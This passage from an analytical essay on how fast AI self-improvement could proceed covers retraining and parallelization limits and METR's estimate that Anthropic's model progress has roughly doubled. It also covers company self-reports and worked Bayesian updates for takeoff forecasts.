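where g is the yearly growth rate of algorithms and hardware together, in natural-logarithm units. Algorithms that improve threefold a year and hardware that improves 1.35-fold give a g of 1.40, so the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, it would be about one month. An acceleration in AI research would therefore give companies a strong reason to shorten their training runs.

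Eth and Davidson considered whether AI could keep shortening its own training. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson worked out how much retraining would slow the loop. On his median estimates, software has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. For the whole loop to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. The company can do this by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, rather than a better one in the same time. The pace then doubles after every six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where the pace would have doubled after every software doubling, it now takes two, so acceleration takes twice as long.

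That calculation assumes the company has been shortening its training runs all along. A second calculation assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, when software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025 but training still takes 100 days. The durations below run until the model reaches infinity, which stands in for whatever limit would come first. The lower rows also start with faster research.

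| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that retraining would not stop an explosion, but that one lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or AI improves a lot without retraining. Training runs were getting longer when Epoch AI measured them, which makes the second calculation look more relevant. But companies chose long runs because they were worthwhile at the old pace of progress. If AI takes over research gradually, companies will have time to shorten them, and the delay should be closer to 20% than to the threefold increase in the table.

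### Improving AI without a long training run

The most direct way to shorten a training run is to reduce the computation it needs. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The same reduction would shorten a 100-day run to about three and a half hours. Companies have mostly used such gains to train more capable models, so the longest runs grew even as the time needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell. During a takeoff, they would have to choose in every round between a shorter run, which would deliver the next system sooner, and a longer one, which would make it more capable.

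Davidson's retraining model also leaves out the improvements developers make to an AI system after its initial training. These may matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Companies also trained new base models in that period, so later training can't account for the whole difference. Later training also takes time, which would add to the length of each round.

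The shortest rounds come from changing the software around a model, such as the instructions and tools that turn it into an agent. Ord notes that one such round could take seconds, whereas better pre-training takes months and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. But these short rounds improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps redesigning its own tools while its model stays the same will probably run out of improvements soon. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, which suggests that a system revising itself can improve only so much without new data, computing power or feedback from outside, or a new kind of design.

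Quick changes can therefore improve AI between training runs, and each new model creates room for more of them. This makes a takeoff of less than ten months more plausible than the retraining calculation implies, though the quick changes would still depend on the slower cycle of retraining.

### Dividing research among many workers

Even if training were instant, research would take time, because some steps have to wait for others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of making a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

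The basic model has no such limit. It allows for duplicated work through λ, but more researchers always help. If λ is 0.3, a million times as many researchers get 63 times as much done, and a further million-fold increase multiplies that by 63 again. Trammell argues that a project can productively use only a certain number of researchers at any moment. That maximum depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results, such as systems that let teams of AI agents work on one project.

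What happens after full automation then depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing AI workforce, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but still faster than the technology being developed, an explosion happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Evidence that r is above 1 can't distinguish between these outcomes, because it comes from a time when companies lacked researchers rather than ways to use them.

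One limit is that some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If each of ten experiments takes a week and builds on the last, the series takes ten weeks no matter how many researchers there are. More chips allow more series to run at the same time, but shortening any one series requires faster chips, faster methods or more informative experiments.

The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers help only if they come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell expects them to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately, and this could bring a large one-time gain. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one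 Bohr.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and argues that new insights come one after another, so adding AI researchers would not produce them any sooner. Faster thinking would, and a system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in a few days. The claim that more researchers would not help seems too strong, since different researchers can follow different leads at the same time. Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a single machine with many times the capacity of a human mind might be far more productive than the same capacity divided among separate researchers, because all its parts could share everything they know. If AI developers can turn extra computing power into better or faster minds rather than more minds, limits on coordination matter less.

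Nobody knows how soon these limits would start to matter, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find out at what number of agents adding more stops helping, and how much that number rises with better tools.

### Testing as a delay that companies choose

Companies can also lengthen the round on purpose by testing a new system before they let it work on the next one. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. This gap is only a loose guide to how long testing takes, because companies have other reasons to delay an announcement and can use a new model for their own research in the meantime.

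Testing slows a takeoff less if research continues during the tests. In the example with upgrades every three months, suppose each new generation of AI researchers has to pass a month of tests before it starts work, while the previous generation keeps working. The 500-fold improvement then takes about 22 months instead of 19. With three months of tests for each generation, it would take 26 months. If all research stopped during each one-month test, the six tests would add six months.

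Longer rounds also make each new system a bigger step up from the last. With yearly upgrades, the third upgrade makes the AI researchers about nine times as good in a single step. That adds to Ord's worry about having little chance to learn from weaker systems. One restriction Ord lists is a speed limit on how much AI may improve in a month. This would limit the gains directly, whereas a rule about testing time alone would leave companies free to take fewer and larger steps.

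## What has been measured inside the AI companies

Enforcing a speed limit of the kind Ord lists would require measuring how fast a company's AI is improving. Outsiders can rarely do this, because companies keep their newest models and most of their research data secret. In the most detailed attempt so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. Other figures from inside AI companies range from no significant speed-up to staff estimates that they are twelve times as productive, largely because the figures measure different things.

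### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined training compute, headcount, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and records of how much algorithms had improved. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

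METR measured the pace of Anthropic's AI progress using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio is a pace multiplier, which compares how fast AI capabilities improve with how fast they improved in a stated earlier period. At this rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

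The estimate depends partly on models the public has not seen. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published a multiplier of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

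Other reasonable ways of doing the calculation give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The 95% interval doesn't cover this uncertainty about method, so METR's overall judgement is a better guide. Most of the project's staff think the pace on well-specified tasks is about twice what it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

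METR had not expected to see a clear acceleration. Research gets harder as it advances, and progress depends heavily on compute, so a faster pace would require some input to grow much faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The remaining possible causes are more staff, unusually good ideas from people, and AI.

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI then multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues use in their forecast. At the same 80% share, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.2 if the pace has risen 1.3-fold, and by about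 2.1 if it has tripled.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress over the next twelve months, and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. This is some evidence that a shortage of experiments or data won't soon end the acceleration. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and is not confident in the result. Anthropic's compute was also still growing, so the finding doesn't show how long progress would last on a fixed number of chips.

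People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. It cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for the 80% figure and the lack of bottlenecks. Publishing the evidence might not have settled these questions, since much of it has several plausible interpretations and METR's own staff disagree about it.

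Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish and METR agree on many conclusions, including that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine precisely.

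Anthropic's private estimates were also close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

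KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

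Another limit is that AECI measures performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI can do well on such tasks and still be much less useful in practice. For example, METR's *Notes* describe a test in which recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic checks. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them.

This gap shows that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is, but they overstate the acceleration only if the gap is growing. METR also saw evidence pointing the other way, since AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, which makes further gains harder to detect.

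The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. If Anthropic's normal pace were 25% faster than the one METR used, for instance, the multiplier would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

### What the companies report about themselves

Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October 2026, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

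But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because AI's help could have kept the index rising at its old rate as research got harder.

It is hard to say whether AI helps Anthropic more than it helps Google DeepMind. The companies use different indexes, and each compares its progress with its own past. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, its multiplier would be higher than Google DeepMind's even if both were now improving equally fast.

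OpenAI's *Research acceleration* mostly measures how much the company's researchers use AI. Its figures for tokens and experiments per researcher don't show how much faster OpenAI's models improved.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research work AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even this large a rise has only a modest direct effect on speed. If AI did its 26% instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%.

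For research to go twice as fast, people would also have to do that 74% about one and a half times as fast. AI assistance could plausibly make them that much faster. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that most of the speed-up comes from AI helping people with their work.

### From twelvefold productivity to a doubled pace

Measures of AI's effect at Anthropic differ by a factor of six:

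| Measure | Period | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | October 2026 | 12 |
| Code merged per contributor per day | April to June 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Staff estimates of their own output | March 2026 | 4 |
| Pace of improvement on AECI | Since October 2025 | 1.9 |

The twelvefold figure comes mainly from informal polls on the messaging service Slack. It is double what employees reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because making one person more productive is not the same as speeding up the whole company.

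People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's tools are much better, but METR has found a similar experiment hard to run, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also criticised an earlier survey of the company's staff for its sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions.

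Part of the gap comes from the difference between speed and value. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A chart that takes two hours by hand might take five minutes with AI, which is 24 times as fast, but the chart probably adds little value if nobody would have made it by hand.

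#### Converting code into research

In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa works out what eight times as much merged code implies for research. He uses the increase in code to estimate how much more each researcher gets done, then uses that to estimate the speed of the company's research.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with code. In the simplest model, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, each researcher's output rises by

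8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

The other half of the work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, goes no faster, so research output rises much less than the amount of code.

This result changes surprisingly little if coding is easier or harder to substitute for other work:

| σ between coding and other work | How much faster AI must make coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
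|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it once AI makes it quick. They could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, and a smaller gain in coding speed is enough to produce eight times as much. The two effects almost cancel when code output has risen about eightfold. If code could not substitute for other work at all (σ = 0), code output could not have risen more than twofold, so Kwa can rule that case out.

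The second step allows for the compute that research needs. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (researcher output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, multiplying each researcher's output by 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, times as fast. An eightfold increase in code therefore less than doubles research speed. To double research speed through labour alone, each researcher would have to get about 3.5 times as much done.

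Anthropic's compute was also growing. If it tripled every year, the formula implies that this alone would raise research effort about 1.6-fold a year. But compute growth was already raising research effort in the earlier period, and METR found that training compute had not started growing faster, so a steady rise in compute would not explain why the pace increased.

#### How much the extra code is worth

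The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each line of code is worth as much as before. AI probably speeds up simple code more than difficult, important code. In one of Kwa's examples, researchers write simple code 14 times as fast and important code 2.4 times as fast, and each researcher's output rises about 2.4-fold.

AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). If the same applied at Anthropic, useful code output would have risen about 4.4-fold instead of eightfold. Kwa also adjusts for the difference between simple and important code, and gets 1.8 to 2.1 times the output per researcher. By the formula, research would then be only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

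Longer code probably explains only part of the increase, though. Code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times the earlier level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when this rise began, so a switch from human to AI style can't explain most of it.

Researchers may also write code that hardly matters, perhaps because working with AI is fun. A comment on the forum copy of Kwa's note similarly objects that, in product development, AI lets people test more ideas at lower cost, but they come up with good ones about as often as before. If the same is true of AI research, the number of successful ideas will grow more slowly than the amount of code.

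Other assumptions make the estimate too low. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, output would rise 3.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold. After weighing these assumptions, Kwa estimates an increase of about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

Putting 2.5 into the formula makes research about 1.66 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that the central figures in METR's later assessment imply for AI's contribution. The agreement is partly luck, because Kwa used data from the spring while METR's assessment runs to October, and the exponent of 0.55 is only a rough guess. Faster research also doesn't raise capabilities in exact proportion, because new ideas get harder to find.

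The staff polls are hard to take literally. By the same formula, if every researcher were really twelve times as productive, research would go about 3.9 times as fast even with no extra compute. That is well above METR's range for the overall pace, so either the polls greatly exaggerate the gain or extra labour speeds up research less than the formula assumes.

Other outside estimates were lower than Kwa's. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tentatively put the multiplier for research labour as a whole at 1.55. It also estimated that a true fourfold gain in labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times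 as fast.

By Kwa's formula, a labour gain of 1.55 would speed up research only about 1.3-fold. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's central estimate is clearly higher. Outsiders may have underestimated AI's help from the start, or the help may have grown quickly as Anthropic trained better models over the summer. METR's public evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

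### Faster progress or a one-time gain

Researchers can also look for acceleration in public data instead of companies' own accounts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress for acceleration in April 2026: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

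Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line, which means steady progress, to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the data available up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This tests a curve better than fitting it to all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

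Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions across them came from two straight lines, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it. Reasoning models scored higher from the start and improved two to three times as fast.

New training methods could have produced this pattern by moving AI onto a steeper but still steady path, even if AI contributed little to the research. A self-improvement loop that kept getting stronger should instead bend the trend upwards. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, so the data can't rule out either explanation.

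WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on these conditions in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

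The time-horizon measure has another problem. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the lengths of tasks AI can complete with 50% and 80% reliability used to grow at similar rates, but the 50% length has recently grown much faster. Measurement noise may account for some of the difference.

Newer training methods could also have sped up progress temporarily. Companies at first used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total training compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, they can no longer do that, and progress could slow again even if AI keeps helping with the research.

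This explanation fits the jump in 2024 better than the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, so it already includes about a year in which companies were developing reasoning models. The arrival of those models alone can't explain why Anthropic's pace rose afterwards. Reinforcement learning could still have contributed if Anthropic expanded it mainly after October 2025, by moving compute from pre-training without making total compute grow faster.

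METR examined how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how much a shift in compute between them contributed to the acceleration. If a one-time shift was the main cause, the pace should eventually fall back. By October 2026, METR had seen evidence that some growth rates were still rising.

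## What should change a forecast of speed, and by how much

News about AI research can change a forecast of when AI will take over the research, how fast progress will be afterwards, or both. Longer time horizons and more AI-written code mainly affect the date, because they show how close AI is to doing the research. The speed depends on the returns to research, bottlenecks, and whether the pace of progress keeps rising. Better coding agents are therefore weak evidence that takeoff will last months rather than years.

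### Sooner is not the same as faster

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why its author revised their forecasts in spring 2026, mostly by changing the dates. Several new models in a row had beaten expectations. The length of task that AI could complete had doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, and agents were finishing very large programming tasks when the results were easy to check. This suggests that AI will automate programming sooner, but it is little evidence about whether AI improves faster than research gets harder.

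Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had predicted. If Naam is right, AI will take over research later than the forecasters think, but the takeoff after that could still last only months.

Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction in the data they want companies to report. They ask for data on bottlenecks and the returns to research, which would help judge how likely an intelligence explosion is. They also ask how much research AI has automated and how fast AI is progressing, which would help detect the start of one. A single measurement of pace mainly shows whether the loop has started to matter, but several in a row also show whether it is getting stronger.

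### A doubled pace or a pace that keeps doubling

If AI progress held steady at double its old pace, the next three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace started at double and kept doubling every year, the same three years would bring about 20 years' worth. The two paths are hard to tell apart at first, because after one year the totals are 2 and 2.9 years' worth.

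METR's estimate for Anthropic is an average over about a year, so it fits more than one path. Anthropic's rate of progress could have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there. It could also have climbed steadily from the old rate to 2.8 times that rate now, which would give the same average.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a lasting doubled pace, as long as staff and chips keep growing as fast as before. A pace that keeps rising while those inputs grow no faster is much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

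### Predictions for the next twelve months

Here, "months" means that AI goes from doing all AI research to far surpassing human researchers in under a year. "Years" means that self-improvement sustains itself but takes longer to reach that point. The third possibility is that it does not sustain itself.

Someone who expects months should predict that AI progress will probably be at least four times the old rate by late 2027 and still speeding up. They should also expect additional AI researchers to keep helping even if the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Someone who expects years should also predict a rising pace, but probably one that stays below four times the old rate because experiments and other slow steps limit it. A sceptic should expect the pace to stay near double the old rate, or to fall once companies have finished adopting agents and moving compute into new kinds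 of training.

A fourfold pace would not completely rule out the sceptic's view. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software would have to improve seven times as fast. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop with a strength of about 0.86 could eventually produce that speed-up but would still be too weak to sustain itself.

### A worked update

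A forecaster can turn such predictions into an update by estimating how likely each result would be under each view. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Pace a year from now, compared with the old rate | If months | If years | If no self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four times | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Still near double | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Anything else | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

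Suppose the forecaster starts with 20% for months, 50% for years and 30% for no self-sustaining loop. If the pace reaches four times the old rate, each starting probability is multiplied by the matching number in the top row:

- Months: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120
- Years: 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125
- No self-sustaining loop: 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009

These add up to 0.254. Dividing each by the total gives 47% for months, 49% for years and 4% for no self-sustaining loop. If the pace stays near double, the same calculation gives 7%, 52% and 41%.

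Even a fourfold pace would leave the months and years scenarios about equally likely. The forecaster thought this result 20 times as likely in the months scenario as in the scenario with no self-sustaining loop, but only 2.4 times as likely as in the years scenario. Distinguishing months from years requires further measurements. If the pace took a year to go from double to fourfold, another doubling within six months would favour months, while a doubling that took another full year would favour years.

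The result also depends on when the forecaster expects AI to take over research. Someone who expects a months-long takeoff to begin in 2030 has little reason to predict a fourfold pace in 2027. If they raise the 0.15 in the table to 0.40, a pace that stays near double lowers their probability of a months-long takeoff only from 20% to about 16%.

#### Allowing for a bad measurement

The calculation so far assumes that the measured pace is accurate. Robin Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, lists other possible explanations for METR's result, including a one-time jump, saturated benchmarks and companies optimising for the measure. He also points out that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI had greatly raised their productivity.

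Suppose there is a 30% chance that next year's measurement is worthless, meaning that its result doesn't depend on which view is right. If worthless measurements produce each result as often as the forecaster expected overall, the forecaster should make only 70% of the change they would make if they were sure the measurement wasn't worthless.

| Evidence | Months | Years | No self-sustaining loop |
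|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Fourfold pace, reliable measurement | 47% | 49% | 4% |
| Fourfold pace, 30% chance it is worthless | 39% | 49% | 11% |
| Near-double pace, reliable measurement | 7% | 52% | 41% |
| Near-double pace, 30% chance it is worthless | 11% | 51% | 38% |

Doubt about the measurement most affects the probability of the sceptic's view, which is 11% after a fourfold result instead of 4%. The two results could be wrong for different reasons, since tuning models to benchmarks could make progress look faster than it is, and saturated benchmarks could hide an acceleration.

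The starting pace is uncertain too. METR's range is 1.3 to three, so an estimate of four next year could mean anything from a rise of a third to a tripling. Next year's estimate will therefore be most useful if METR recalculates this year's pace with the same methods and benchmarks.

### How forecasters revised

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions within a year:

| Update | What changed |
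|---|---|
| December 2025 | Its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Its forecasts became slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All its forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027 |

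The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The December and November changes both depended on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the research itself. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of that speedup in December, and METR's report then raised it again.

Patel changed his forecast by even more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. He cites METR's report, progress in mathematics, and how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. The tenth of researchers who used them most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them at the beginning of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

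That rise in spending is evidence about when AI will take over research. Patel's view that automated research will produce many years' worth of progress in one year depends more on the comparison with mathematics. His revision is therefore better supported on the timing of the takeover than on the speed of progress afterward.

These forecasts are also not independent of one another. METR's report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's revision and part of the reason for Patel's. Anyone who revises a forecast because of METR's report, and then again because these forecasters changed their minds, counts much of the same evidence twice.

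### *AI 2027* against the record

Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted in *AI 2027* that AI would make research on algorithms ten times as fast during 2027. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress would be about 5.5 times as fast. Overall progress at four times the old pace by late 2027 would therefore still be slower than the scenario.

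The record up to August 2026 was mixed. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts cites the group's own assessment from early 2026, which put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but AI's help with research at only 17% of the predicted level. The overall figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90% of the prediction. Research speed-ups still lagged well behind, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

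Three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's help was five months ahead of the scenario. They had also changed how they measured that help, so AI may not have improved that much in three months. In August they relied mainly on staff surveys and researchers' judgement. One estimate they used, from Ryan Greenblatt, was that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive. By the rough formula that Kwa uses, that would make research only about 1.34 times as fast. In November they used METR's benchmark data, which implied that AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. By the same formula, with no extra compute, each researcher would have to be about 2.6 times as productive for that speed-up.

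The November figure also depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI had caused only half of it, a doubled pace would imply that AI had sped up progress 1.33-fold, barely above the 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up Greenblatt had expected for the year. *AI 2027* could therefore be ahead of or behind events on its most important prediction, depending on AI's share of the acceleration, which outsiders can't check.

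### New evidence or a late correction

Even a careful forecast should change a lot after an improbable result, as long as the measurement is sound. Suppose a forecaster put 90% on a model of AI progress in which a large speed-up had a 4% chance, and 10% on a faster model in which it had a 40% chance. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should raise the faster model's probability from 10% to about 53%.

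But Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters were late to respond to evidence that was already available. According to him, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Anyone who still expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold in November had either missed that estimate or decided not to trust it. Some distrust was reasonable, because Anthropic was reporting on itself.

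The AI Futures Project's August forecast shows how much such discounts can matter. The group's simple model assumes that the extra speed AI gives programmers doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, or about 4.2 doublings.

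Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. A doubling time of five months puts full automation of coding in about May 2028, while three and a half months puts it in about November 2027. Taking the surveys at face value would have made the August forecast half a year earlier, without any information from METR.

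METR's independent check of the acceleration was still new evidence, and it gave forecasters who had distrusted Anthropic's own figures good reason to change their minds. Forecasters who had simply ignored those figures were mostly making a correction they should have made earlier.

The case for revising the speed of takeoff is weaker, because METR did not measure how fast AI would improve with a fixed number of chips. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He notes that small differences in acceleration can shift a forecast date a lot, so plans should also work if AI takes longer.

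### The data that would help most

A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones said that METR's report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra said that the debate most urgently needs far more concrete evidence. Forecasters would learn much more about speed from some of the missing data than from the rest.

The most useful figure may be how quickly AI of a given ability gets cheaper to run. In Tadepalli's simulations, this was the largest source of uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking this efficiency every year, for both training and running models. Companies could do much of this with data they already have, though they might sometimes need to run new tests or train new models.

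Forecasters also need to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and the compute to run AI researchers, because estimates of the loop's strength depend heavily on the split. They can't work out the split from total compute spending, which rises whether a company runs more AI researchers or buys more chips for experiments that people still design.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists 14 measures, many of which concern how much AI does and how well people supervise it. Those it recommends for tracking the extent of automation include the number of researchers, the uses of compute and the share of research spending that goes to compute, all of which companies could record fairly easily. Governments could collect the spending and compute figures confidentially and publish industry totals. That would partly address Anthropic's objection that publishing its data could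 help competitors, but totals could hide an acceleration at a single company.

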